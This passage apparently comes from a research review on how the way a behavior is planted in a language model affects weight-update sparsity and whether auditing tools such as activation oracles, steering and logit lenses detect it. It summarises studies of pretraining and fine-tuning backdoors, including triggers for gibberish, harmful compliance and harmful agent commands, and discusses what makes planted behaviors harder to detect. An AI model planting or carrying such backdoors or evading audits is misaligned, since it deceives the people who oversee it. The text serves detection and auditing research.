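This helps explain why DPO's updates are sparse while SimPO behaves like SFT. A method that learns from fixed pairs can behave like RL or like SFT, depending on how closely the pairs resemble what the model would write. However, several of these figures come from public checkpoints that differ in more than their data, and nobody has tested the effect of changing only the data in one model.

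A later paper offers a mathematical reason for the pattern. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, use a quantity called the diagonal Fisher, $F_i$, which measures how sensitive the model's own responses are to weight $i$. They show that the average training signal for that weight, $g_i$, obeys

$$|g_i|\le s\sqrt{F_i}$$

where $s$ depends on the method. For RL, $s$ is the typical spread of the rewards. For SFT it measures the mismatch between the data and the model. The Italian example gives $s=0.49$ for RL, 1.22 for SFT on the model's own filtered answers, and 2.67 for SFT on the risotto lover's. The same weight can therefore receive a signal over five times as strong from the outside text. This is only an upper limit on a single step, so it permits a denser update without guaranteeing one.

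The Fisher values also predicted where learning would happen. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL on mathematics, the top 1% of weights by Fisher value contained 47% of the top 1% by training signal. Zhang and colleagues then picked weights before training and froze the rest. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse, although they acknowledge that more than one small set may support the learning. They ran these tests for RL and a related method that also samples from the model, but not for SFT.

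This makes "planted by supervised fine-tuning" too broad a description of a model organism. In AuditBench, a Claude model wrote the demonstrations used to train the Llama model. If the Llama model had written its own, with the desired behavior specified in a system prompt, the resulting update might have looked more like one from RL.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

The bfloat16 format loses changes that are small compared with the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a typical example. With a learning rate of 0.000003, one step moves a weight by roughly that amount. A weight of 0.01 needs a change of about 0.00004, 13 times as much, before its stored value changes. Only weights smaller than about 0.0008 can be expected to change in a single step.

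Many training programs avoid losing these small steps by keeping a second copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format, and rounding it to bfloat16 when the model runs. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model in five RL settings. Less than 1% of the bfloat16 values changed between consecutive synchronizations, but the sparsity appeared only when the program rounded the weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran the same training in float32, the models performed just as well and their updates were not sparse.

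Rounding can't explain the whole difference between RL and SFT, since both use bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with each weight's size and still found 36–92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6–18.8% after SFT. They also point out that their software accumulates small updates in float32, so repeated updates in the same direction would eventually produce a visible change. The updates to the unchanged weights must therefore be staying small or canceling out.

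*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for cancellation. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of past gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights). In SFT, each new gradient pointed almost exactly along that average, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In RL the similarity was −0.007, so each new gradient was practically unrelated to the earlier ones. This suggests that SFT's steps added up while many of RL's did not. The paper uses the result to argue about optimizers and doesn't link it to sparsity.

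The main experiment replaced the Adam optimizer with plain gradient descent. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so even weights with tiny gradients take sizable steps. On mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, Adam changed 8.7% of the weights and plain gradient descent changed 0.01%, yet their average scores were 55.6 and 55.8. The update from plain gradient descent also had lower rank, with 26% of the possible directions covering 99% of its squared magnitude, compared with 88% for Adam. Changing only the optimizer could therefore make the same RL-trained skill look hundreds of times more or less sparse.

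### Updates away from the strongest directions

Zhu and colleagues think the position of the changed weights is more informative than their number. They compared five RL models derived from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but trained with different data and algorithms. Within one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. In one attention matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

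To test whether the ancestor's structure caused this, the researchers rotated or rearranged some attention matrices in another model without changing its outputs, then ran RL again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the rest.

They also compared the locations of the changes with each matrix's strongest singular directions. They call a weight "principal" if it is among the largest entries in a version of the matrix rebuilt from those directions alone. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and barely rotated the strongest directions. SFT rotated them much more, even in a pair of models with similar mathematics scores. The two preference-trained models they examined, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, followed the RL pattern.

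Rounding could explain the finding about principal weights. These weights tend to be large, and large weights need a larger update before bfloat16 records any change, so RL may be pushing principal weights as hard as the others without the change showing. The rotation measurements are less vulnerable to this problem, as is another of the group's experiments, which let RL change only a chosen set of weights. Training only the most principal half gave the worst progress, while training only small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the full run.

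The overlap between runs measures which weights change, but not the direction of the changes. *Sparsity Curse* found that the updates of two RL models at the same layer were almost perpendicular. If both findings hold generally, RL tends to change the same weights whatever behavior is being trained, but in unrelated directions. An investigator would then learn more from a map of the changed weights about the model that training started from than about the behavior.

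### A sparse update need not be a localized behavior

DPO updated 18.6% of Tulu 3's 8 billion weights, or about 1.5 billion weights spread across every part of the network. Plain gradient descent changed only 0.01%, or about 800,000 weights, but these were also spread across all the layers. An investigator who knew exactly which weights had changed would therefore still have no particular layer or component to examine.

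The behavior also depends on the weights that stayed the same. Changing one weight in an early layer alters the residual stream, which every later layer then processes using what it learned in pretraining. Even the site of a successful edit is a poor guide to where the model stores a fact, and there is no reason to expect a count of unchanged weights to be a better guide to where a behavior sits.

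The float32 result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a sparse update means a localized behavior. Two models learned the same task equally well, but only one had a sparse update, because the computer rounded their numbers differently. Testing whether a behavior is localized requires intervening on the model's components while it runs, which none of the sparsity studies did.

### What is known about planted behaviors

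Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, used RL to plant a backdoor with only about 200 poisoned examples and saw almost no loss in the models' other abilities. But none of these studies compares where the same planted behavior sits in the network after SFT and after RL. The model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained with DPO don't provide this comparison either, because DPO updates can be sparse or dense.

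If RL-planted behaviors follow the pattern of RL-trained skills, they should be harder for some tools to detect. ROME edits and LoRA training both tend to leave strong singular directions that a tool can look for, whereas RL with full fine-tuning appears to barely change the strongest directions. An investigator with the ancestor model could still subtract its weights and study the difference, but if the training used Adam, that difference would be spread over most of the available directions.

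It is harder to predict whether RL would also leave the readable shift that narrow SFT leaves on unrelated text. A reward for mentioning submarines would encourage the same kind of constant preference for certain words if it ignored the context, but not if it penalized irrelevant mentions. The design of the reward could therefore matter as much as the choice of RL over SFT.

A fair comparison would plant the same behavior in the same model in three ways: SFT on another model's demonstrations, SFT on the model's own filtered responses, and RL. The model would need to show the behavior occasionally from the start, or RL would have nothing to reward. If SFT on the model's own responses gave a result similar to RL, the difference between RL and SFT on demonstrations would be due to the source of the text, and experimenters could get much of the effect of RL without running it.

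## What changes when the behavior is learned during pretraining?

A fine-tuned model organism starts as a model that can already write fluent English and hold a conversation, so the planted behavior is almost the only thing left to learn. If the behavior is in the pretraining data instead, the model learns it alongside grammar, geography and everything else, and almost none of the training text relates to it.

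This removes the incentive for the constant shift that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found in narrowly fine-tuned models. In the earlier baking example, the best constant for a model trained only on baking documents was about 1.69. Now suppose baking documents make up 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. The share of baking words near the start of documents is then

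$$0.999\times2\%+0.001\times10\%=2.008\%$$

and the best constant falls to about 0.004. The model gains practically nothing by favoring baking words everywhere, so it has to learn when to expect them.

Investigators also lack a clean baseline for model diffing when the behavior is learned during pretraining, because the only model that predates pretraining is a network of random weights. Comparing the finished chatbot with its pretrained version doesn't help much, since both contain the behavior and subtracting one from the other tends to cancel it. An experimenter with enough computing power could pretrain a second model on the same corpus without the planted text. But networks that start from different random weights learn partly different units, as *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes from earlier research, so much of the difference between two such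 models would be unrelated to the planted behavior.

### How much planted text it takes

Most of the evidence comes from security research, where planting text in training data is called poisoning. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned text as a share of the corpus, which suggests that larger models, trained on more text, need more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

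The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

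The poisoned documents were meant to teach a very simple behavior, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 or 500, models of every size learned the behavior, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The larger models needed about the same number of poisoned documents as the smaller ones, even though they had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

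The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed number with two fixed shares of the corpus.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |
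| Documents needed for a share of 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

The largest model needed no more than 250 documents. It would have needed about 5,400 to match the smallest model if their share of the training data had determined the outcome. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

The researchers checked the result with a second behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger. This time they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the added data, but success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more of them when many fell into the same training batch, perhaps because it then made fewer separate updates on them.

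The number of poisoned examples needed to plant the behavior was also nearly constant in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Each of the three behaviors is a single fixed reaction to a fixed phrase, and gibberish doesn't need to mean anything. A secret loyalty or a tendency to flatter would have to show up differently in different conversations, and Souly's group leave open whether such behaviors need more data. The constant is also known to hold only across a roughly twentyfold range of model sizes.

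### What survived later training

A behavior planted in pretraining has to survive the training that turns the model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this from start to finish, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then trained them with SFT and DPO on ordinary helpful and harmless conversations.

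| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger? | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the text of the prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Favoring one product or false claim over another | No | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

In the failed case in the last row, the trigger still changed what the models wrote, often into incoherent text, but a safety classifier did not rate their answers less safe than those of unpoisoned models. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models had too little training to learn such a complicated response. The behavior in that row was also the only one that the later training directly opposed, since that training taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

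Zhang's group also tried smaller amounts of poisoned text for the gibberish behavior. It clearly persisted when the poison made up 0.001% of the corpus, or a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. This agrees fairly well with Souly's experiment, where 168,000 tokens of poison failed and 420,000 succeeded, even though the two groups used different poisoned texts and Zhang's group measured the behavior after further training. Because Zhang's group trained every model on the same amount of text, they could not tell whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the corpus mattered.

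Early evidence on more complex behaviors was discouraging for building model organisms this way. Souly's group reported that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, though they used fairly small models and only SFT. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues described a backdoor that did survive. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, and then trained them to carry out tasks on a computer, using clean data for SFT, DPO and RL. The target behavior was a harmful command.

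With the more effective of two types of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model showed the behavior for 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. The two smaller models ended at 51.9% and 13.1%. All three were trained on the same amount of poison, so the increase with size isn't due to a larger dose. With the other trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them showed the behavior, so these percentages are not expression rates. A backdoor that appeared in only 8% of responses to every prompt would score about 93%. This measure suits a study of security, where one harmful command may be enough, but it makes the behavior look stronger than a typical planted habit with a similar score.

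The dose also mattered more than it had for gibberish, where Zhang's group found that cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% made little difference. When Hu's group made the same cut in their largest model, using the less effective trigger, the score fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. They trained only one model at each of the lower doses, so the slight rise is probably noise. A near-constant number of documents may be enough for a model to acquire some trace of a behavior, but how strongly the behavior appears after later training can depend heavily on the dose.

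The way the poisoned text presented the behavior made an even larger difference. The 4-billion-parameter model's final score was 92.7% when the documents stated the rule connecting the trigger to the action, and 3.2% when they demonstrated it in example conversations. Hu's group think clean conversations overwrite a learned response more easily than they correct a learned belief, but they did not check this by looking inside the models. If they are right, the difference between documents and demonstrations in AuditBench may have a counterpart in pretraining. Descriptions may then leave behavior that lasts longer, as well as wording that is easier to recover.

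The pretrained models rarely showed the backdoor until SFT had taught them the chat format. A low score straight after pretraining therefore doesn't show that a model failed to learn the behavior. The model may have learned it but not yet the chat format used in the test.

### Variety changes where a fact is stored

None of these poisoning experiments examined how the models encoded what they had learned. The best evidence about encoding comes from small models trained on invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained models on the biographies from scratch, fine-tuned them to answer questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

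Models trained on one biography per person learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Models trained on five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different words and a different order, answered 96.6% correctly. Each kind of variety also helped on its own, with accuracy reaching 41% for five rewordings in a fixed order and 70% for five reorderings of the same sentences.

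To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pretrained models and trained nearly linear probes to predict each attribute from the final layer's activations at different points in a biography. When each person had only one biography, a probe's accuracy at predicting the employer stayed around 2% from the name until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model seems to have tied the employer to the preceding details, as if it had learned that "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta", and a question that gives only the name leaves those details out. When each person had five varied biographies, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly from the activations at the name.

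The same fact can therefore end up in different places depending on how varied the training text is. A tool that reads activations at the subject of a sentence, as ROME does to find a key, could find nothing there if the model was trained on uniform text, even though the model can recite the fact.

How a model encodes a planted fact can also depend on text that never mentions the fact, and on when the model sees that text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. When they saved the questions for fine-tuning instead, fine-tuning could not repair the poor encoding, whether they used LoRA or changed every weight. A model more than five times the size, trained for longer, had the same problem. Including varied biographies of some people also made facts about the others easier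 to extract.

These experiments mostly used small models that saw the same biographies hundreds of times, and a person's employer is much simpler than a habit. The experiments also separate the timing of training from the variety of the text, which are easy to confuse because pretraining corpora are usually varied. Some of what looks like an effect of early training may come from that variety. A few hundred near-identical poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus are not varied, while a fine-tuning set of 40,000 different documents can be.

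### Is a behavior planted earlier harder to detect?

Szablewski and colleagues did not plant behaviors in their integrated models before the DPO stage. They expect that the earlier a behavior is planted, the harder it would be to detect, because the training signal would be more diffuse and more entangled with everything else the model learns. They did not test this conjecture, and the evidence for its two parts is mixed.

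The baking calculation suggests that tools relying on a constant shift should fail when the signal is diffuse. But dilution alone doesn't reliably hide a behavior from every tool. When the same researchers diluted their fine-tuning data one to one, it made no consistent difference to activation oracles. These results may not carry over to pretraining, where a dose of 0.1% means roughly a thousand parts of other text to one part of planted text.

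I find the argument from entanglement weaker. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the facts that models learned from varied text were the easiest for probes to read, because the models attached them directly to the person's name. Learning something in many contexts can therefore give it a tidier representation. But the probes needed labeled examples of the attribute, and someone looking for an unknown behavior wouldn't know what labels to use.

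Planting a behavior late may also leave a detectable trace in the model's activations. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. They tested whether linear probes on the activations could predict when the model had learned about a person. The probes distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people left out of the probes' training data. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model instead learned all six sets mixed together from the start, probes did no better than chance.

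A tool could therefore detect a fine-tuned behavior partly because the model learned it last. The true facts that Slocum and colleagues planted alongside their false ones served partly to guard against this. A behavior spread throughout pretraining shouldn't show this sign of being learned last, which supports the conjecture. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared only stages of fine-tuning, so nobody knows how large the difference is between pretraining and fine-tuning.

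Another of Souly's experiments comes closest to testing timing directly. The researchers planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches, with the learning rate held constant. At each point, four batches of poisoned data were enough for the backdoor to work well. The model learned the behavior equally quickly regardless of how much clean text it had already seen.

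Immediately after poisoning, the model also switched languages in response to some phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected most of these mistakes but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly. A behavior planted early gets more of this correction, so it appears by accident less often and an investigator has fewer chances to notice it. Souly's group draw the same conclusion about detection, though they measured only the model's outputs and not what a probe or model diffing would find.

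If this is the main reason early behaviors are hard to detect, the amount of clean training that follows matters more than whether the behavior was planted during pretraining. A backdoor planted a thousand batches before the end of pretraining might look much like a fine-tuned one, and enough clean training might make a fine-tuned backdoor as precise as one planted early.

The missing reference model complicates any test of the conjecture. Szablewski's group found that tools generally worked better when they could compare a model organism with a reference. A tool could therefore do worse on a pretrained behavior even if the network encoded it in the same way as a fine-tuned one. To separate the effect of the missing reference from any difference in encoding, researchers would have to run the tool without a reference on both models, or pretrain reference models without the behavior and measure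 how much two of them differ from each other.

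## Does the route still matter when the behavior is equally strong?

Suppose one model shows its planted behavior in 90% of relevant conversations and another in 45%. An investigator asks each model three relevant questions and needs to see the behavior at least twice to identify it. The investigator will succeed 97% of the time with the stronger model and 43% of the time with the weaker one, even if both models represent the behavior in the same way. Strength can also affect tools that read activations, because the extra training that makes a behavior stronger may change the activations more. A fair comparison of insertion routes therefore needs models that express the behavior equally often, which AuditBench did not provide.

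Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training of their model organisms until the seven versions of each behavior were about equally strong. Some versions were still far easier to read than others. However, no training method consistently produced the easiest version to read, and changing the training text affected how easily a version could be read even when the method stayed the same.

### Seven versions of each behavior

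The behaviors were the submarine habit, the preference for Italian food and the eight false facts about cake, including that a cake needs a quarter cup of vanilla extract and should go straight from the oven into the freezer.

Six of the seven versions were trained post hoc on DPO pairs, transcripts or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh used integrated DPO, which puts the behavior into the model's normal preference training. The researchers made the transcripts by keeping only the prompt and the preferred response from each DPO pair. DPO and transcript training therefore used the same examples of the behavior, but DPO also used the rejected responses.

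Most of the experiments used OLMo2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with public training data. The researchers repeated the training on Gemma 3 1B and made further models with reordered or regenerated data, for a total of 61. They trained all the weights of every model instead of using LoRA, so LoRA can't explain any of the differences.

### Weaving a behavior into preference training

OLMo's own preference data contain 378,301 pairs of responses. To make these data favor Italian food, the researchers went through four steps:

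1. A language model labeled a random sample of the pairs according to whether they concerned food, until it had found at least 1,000 that did and 1,000 that didn't.
2. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the labeled pairs and used it to find the food-related pairs in the whole dataset.
3. A language model rewrote the preferred response in these pairs to favor Italian food. The rejected response stayed the same. The researchers varied the rewriting instructions so that the new responses would not all share one style.
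4. They put the rewritten pairs back and ran the whole DPO stage again, starting from the version of OLMo that had finished SFT but not yet had any preference training.

For example, if a user asked for a quick dinner idea, the preferred answer might change from a stir-fry to a risotto. About 1.2% of the pairs changed, or roughly 4,500. The changes were meant to approximate data that had happened to favor Italian food from the start.

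Rewriting only works for subjects the original data already cover. For submarines, the researchers took pairs from other public datasets, rewrote the preferred response to mention submarines, and used the old preferred response as the rejected one. For cakes, a language model wrote new pairs in which the two responses differed only in one false fact. These additions made up 1.8% and 2.4% of the data, respectively. The researchers also tried the simplest approach, swapping the labels on pairs where only the rejected response showed the behavior. They dropped it because it needs pairs that already differ in the right way and teaches the model to prefer responses the original data marked as worse.

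The Gemma version is less realistic because the researchers added the behavior in a stage that was not part of Gemma's own training. They gave the finished chat model an extra round of preference training on OLMo's data.

### How closely the strengths matched

The researchers measured each model's expression rate on 435 prompts that were not used in its training. The model wrote one response to each prompt, and another language model judged whether the behavior appeared. They chose the learning rate and the amount of training by checking the expression rate on a separate set of prompts.

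In the main comparison, nearly every version showed its behavior at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated DPO version of the same behavior. The exceptions were OLMo's document-trained cake models, which expressed the false facts in 23–24% of responses, compared with 31% for integrated DPO.

A six-point difference between models matters more when the behavior is weak. The original OLMo model mentions submarines in 20.7% of its responses to military prompts, and training added between 54 and 60 percentage points in the models kept for the main comparison. For Italian food, the original rate is 3.0%, and training added between 6.2 and 11.5 points, so one version learned almost twice as much of the behavior as another.

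The methods needed very different amounts of training to make the behavior equally strong. The integrated submarine model was trained on about 7,000 pairs that promoted submarines, scattered through a set of 385,000. The post-hoc DPO model without unrelated data reached a similar expression rate after 368 pairs, at four times the learning rate. Any comparison between these methods therefore includes a difference in the amount of training.

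To measure leakage, the researchers gave each model 1,000 general prompts unrelated to its trigger. The trained models in the main comparison showed the behavior in 0.14% of responses on average, and none exceeded 1.0%. The researchers also had a language model read ordinary responses to unrelated prompts and guess what was unusual about the model that wrote them. Its guesses were almost always wrong, except for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. Because an investigator could partly identify those models from their ordinary answers, the researchers left them and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results.

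### Four tools and their noise floors

The researchers tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. In the main experiments, they applied each tool to the difference in activations between the model organism and its ancestor, the checkpoint from before any preference training on OLMo's data.

- **Activation oracles.** The researchers ran both models on 20 prompts unrelated to the behavior, and the oracle described the activation differences. An investigator model then read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed what training had changed. The score is the share of the judges' verdicts that accepted the guess.
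- **Steering.** As Minder's group had done, the researchers steered each model with its average activation difference while it answered 20 everyday requests, but they took the average over 10,000 chat exchanges instead of web text. An investigator model compared these answers with normal ones and made a guess, which another model graded from 1 to 5.
- **The two lenses.** Each lens converted the average differences into probabilities for tokens. A judge marked which of the 100 most probable tokens were relevant to the behavior, and the score is the total probability of those tokens, averaged over positions in the text.

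High lens scores are easier to get because the judge knows the behavior. A judge looking for submarines will count "naval" as relevant, whereas an investigator who saw the word in a list of 100 might not recognize it as a clue. All four scores also come from whichever tested layer gave the best result for that model, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance.

To estimate how high a model could score by chance, the researchers judged models against behaviors they didn't have. For example, any relevant words the submarine judge finds in an Italian-food model are noise. This noise floor was low for the oracles, at most 6.4% in the middle layer and zero in the later layer. Nearly all the false alarms came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

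The researchers also tried a fifth tool, the sparse autoencoder, on Gemma, but the noise floor ruled it out. On unrelated prompts, only 1 of 12 models scored above that floor. On military prompts, all five submarine models did, but an investigator would first have to know to ask about military subjects.

### Large differences at similar strength

The table shows each OLMo model's expression rate, followed by its best logit-lens score from the middle layer and the last two layers.

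| Version | Cakes: expression, lens score | Italian food: expression, lens score | Submarines: expression, lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6%, 0.20% | 11.5%, 2.4% | 80.5%, 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 29.7%, 0.03% | 12.9%, 1.9% | 77.5%, 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 28.5%, 0.07% | 14.5%, 0.9% | 74.9%, 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 29.0%, 0.01% | 9.2%, 0.1% | 76.6%, 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 30.6%, 0.04% | 11.3%, 0.1% | 75.2%, 68.7% |
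| Documents, mixed data | 24.4%, 2.1% | 14.0%, 0.1% | Excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 23.4%, 2.4% | 11.5%, 0.04% | Excluded |

In the submarine models, the highest lens score is about 20 times the lowest. The model with the lowest score has the highest expression rate, so weaker behavior can't explain its low score. The text of the demonstrations doesn't explain the whole spread either. The unmixed transcript model and the unmixed DPO model learned from the same kind of preferred responses, but the transcript model scored over three times as high.

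The method that scores highest differs from one behavior to another. Transcripts gave the highest score for submarines and some of the lowest for Italian food. Documents led by a wide margin for cakes but scored close to zero for Italian food. Many of the smaller scores may be noise, so their order means little, but the contrast between submarines and cakes doesn't depend on them.

The size of the spread also depends on the tool. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 54 models, Szablewski and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest versions of each behavior after removing scores below the noise floor. Depending on the behavior and the tool, the highest score was between 1.2 and 20.4 times the lowest.

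Integrated DPO comes closest to a consistent result. With activation oracles and steering, it was generally the hardest or second-hardest version to read, across behaviors and base models. The integrated Italian-food model has the highest logit lens score for that behavior, but this is weak evidence that integrated training can make a behavior easier to read. The score comes from the middle layer, where the researchers report that no Italian-food score rises above the noise floor. At the last layer, the integrated model scored 0.009% and the mixed DPO model 0.98%.

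The results also changed with the base model. The researchers compared OLMo and Gemma on two behaviors with two tools. The training methods ranked similarly on both base models when the tool was oracles on the submarine models or steering on the Italian-food models, but quite differently in the other two combinations. A tool that works well on transcript-trained OLMo models may therefore not work as well on transcript-trained Gemma models.

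### Changing the text but not the method

The original submarine data came from real preference datasets, with some responses rewritten. For another set of OLMo models, the researchers had a language model write all the pairs from scratch, then repeated the DPO and transcript training. With the new data, scores fell for every method and tool they compared, though by widely varying amounts, and the ranking of the methods changed.

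Both post-hoc DPO models were harder to read with the new data, even though they mentioned submarines more often, in 80.5% and 80.7% of responses, up from 77.5% and 74.9%. The mixed transcript model's behavior did get weaker, falling from 76.6% to 67.8%. The researchers have not worked out which features of the text make the difference, so an experimenter who finds that one method produces more readable models than another can't yet be sure that the same would hold with another dataset.

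The order of the training examples mattered much less. The researchers trained each OLMo cake model three times with the data in different orders, and the tools' scores barely changed for most of them. This suggests that the differences between methods are not due to chance in individual training runs. However, all the tools scored poorly on the cake models, so their scores had little room to vary. Nobody has repeated the test on the submarine models, where the largest differences appear.

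### How much the reference model contributes

Having a reference model can help greatly. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the unmixed transcript model's own last-layer activations, without a reference model, its submarine score fell from 68.7% to 0.001%.

For example, suppose that at one point in an ordinary text, the ancestor gives "the" a score of 12 and "submarine" a score of −2, and that training raises "submarine" to 1 and leaves "the" unchanged. The trained model is still about 60,000 times as likely to write "the" as "submarine" ($e^{12-1}$). But if we subtract the ancestor's scores, "the" has 0 and "submarine" has 3, which makes "submarine" about 20 times as likely as "the" ($e^3$). The subtraction removes everything the two models have in common, so a change too small to affect the model's writing can dominate the reading.

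The differences between training methods can also disappear when investigators have no reference model. Activation oracles scored about the same on every OLMo version of the Italian-food behavior when they read plain activations, but their scores varied widely when they read activation differences. Advice on which training method makes the hardest test may therefore apply only to investigators who have a reference model.

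The choice of reference model also matters. When some tests were repeated with a "sibling", a model that had gone through the same preference training without the planted behavior, the oracle and steering results were often similar to those with the ancestor, but the logit-lens results were often very different.

### Students that learn only from another model's answers

The researchers also used the finished model organisms as teachers and trained new models on their answers. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, so OLMo learned from Gemma and Gemma from OLMo. They did this to guard against subliminal learning, the effect that led a model fine-tuned only on numbers to prefer cats. They stopped training each student when its expression rate was close to its teacher's.

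The students were much harder to read. Activation oracles identified the behavior 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the models that learned it directly. The result depended on how the teacher had learned the behavior:

| How the teacher learned the behavior | Oracle accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| DPO, integrated or post-hoc | 5.6% |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |

Every student learned by SFT on chat answers. If the tools' scores depended only on the final training method, the type of teacher should have made no difference. The gap between the DPO-teacher and transcript-teacher groups is the best evidence that it did matter, because those groups cover the same three behaviors. The document group has no submarine models, so its average isn't directly comparable.

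The students may have scored low because a smaller share of their training data showed the behavior. The researchers kept all of a teacher's answers to trigger prompts, whether or not they showed it. An Italian-food teacher with an expression rate of 11% would mostly write ordinary answers about food, with an occasional Italian recommendation. Training on these answers would push the student less strongly toward a general preference for Italian words, because most of them don't reward one. In unmixed transcript training, by contrast, every example shows the behavior, and the researchers have to stop early to keep the expression rate at 11%. This explanation is an inference from how the researchers built the data, and testing it would require training students on only the answers that show the behavior.

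That explanation wouldn't account for the difference between types of teacher, because the researchers had matched the teachers for how often they showed the behavior. The teachers' answers must differ in some other way, or their students must have needed different amounts of training to reach the same strength.

Learning from another model's answers doesn't always hide a behavior. The researchers made a few more teachers by instructing an ordinary model in writing to show the behavior, without training it. The oracles identified the behavior relatively well in these teachers' students. But the instructed teachers showed the behavior in as many as 12.5% of their responses to unrelated prompts, and in some of their students it was easy to identify from ordinary answers, so these models don't give a fair comparison.

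### What equal expression rates leave unequal

An expression rate counts a response that mentions submarines once the same as one that discusses them in every paragraph. Two models can therefore both score 75% but differ in how much they write about submarines, how confidently they write about them, and which military questions prompt them to do so. These differences in behavior could explain some of the remaining differences between training methods. The student results also suggest this, since a student can only learn from what its teacher writes.

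The study also can't show how much strength matters. The submarine models had the highest expression rates and the highest lens scores, but they differ from the cake and Italian-food models in subject as well as strength. Szablewski and colleagues suggest training each behavior at several matched levels of strength, which would show whether raising strength from 20% to 80% changes a tool's score more than switching from DPO to transcripts.

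None of the experiments locate the behavior inside the network. A higher score shows that a tool could extract more information from the activations it examined. This might happen because training built a different mechanism, or because the same mechanism had a larger side effect on unrelated text. Intervening on the components of the matched models could distinguish these two explanations.

The models are also small and the behaviors harmless. A model with a billion parameters probably can't deceive deliberately, and a tendency to deceive might leave different traces from a preference for submarines. The integrated models cover only the DPO stage, so they provide no evidence of how readable a behavior would be if it were introduced at another stage.

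### One detector on models made in different ways

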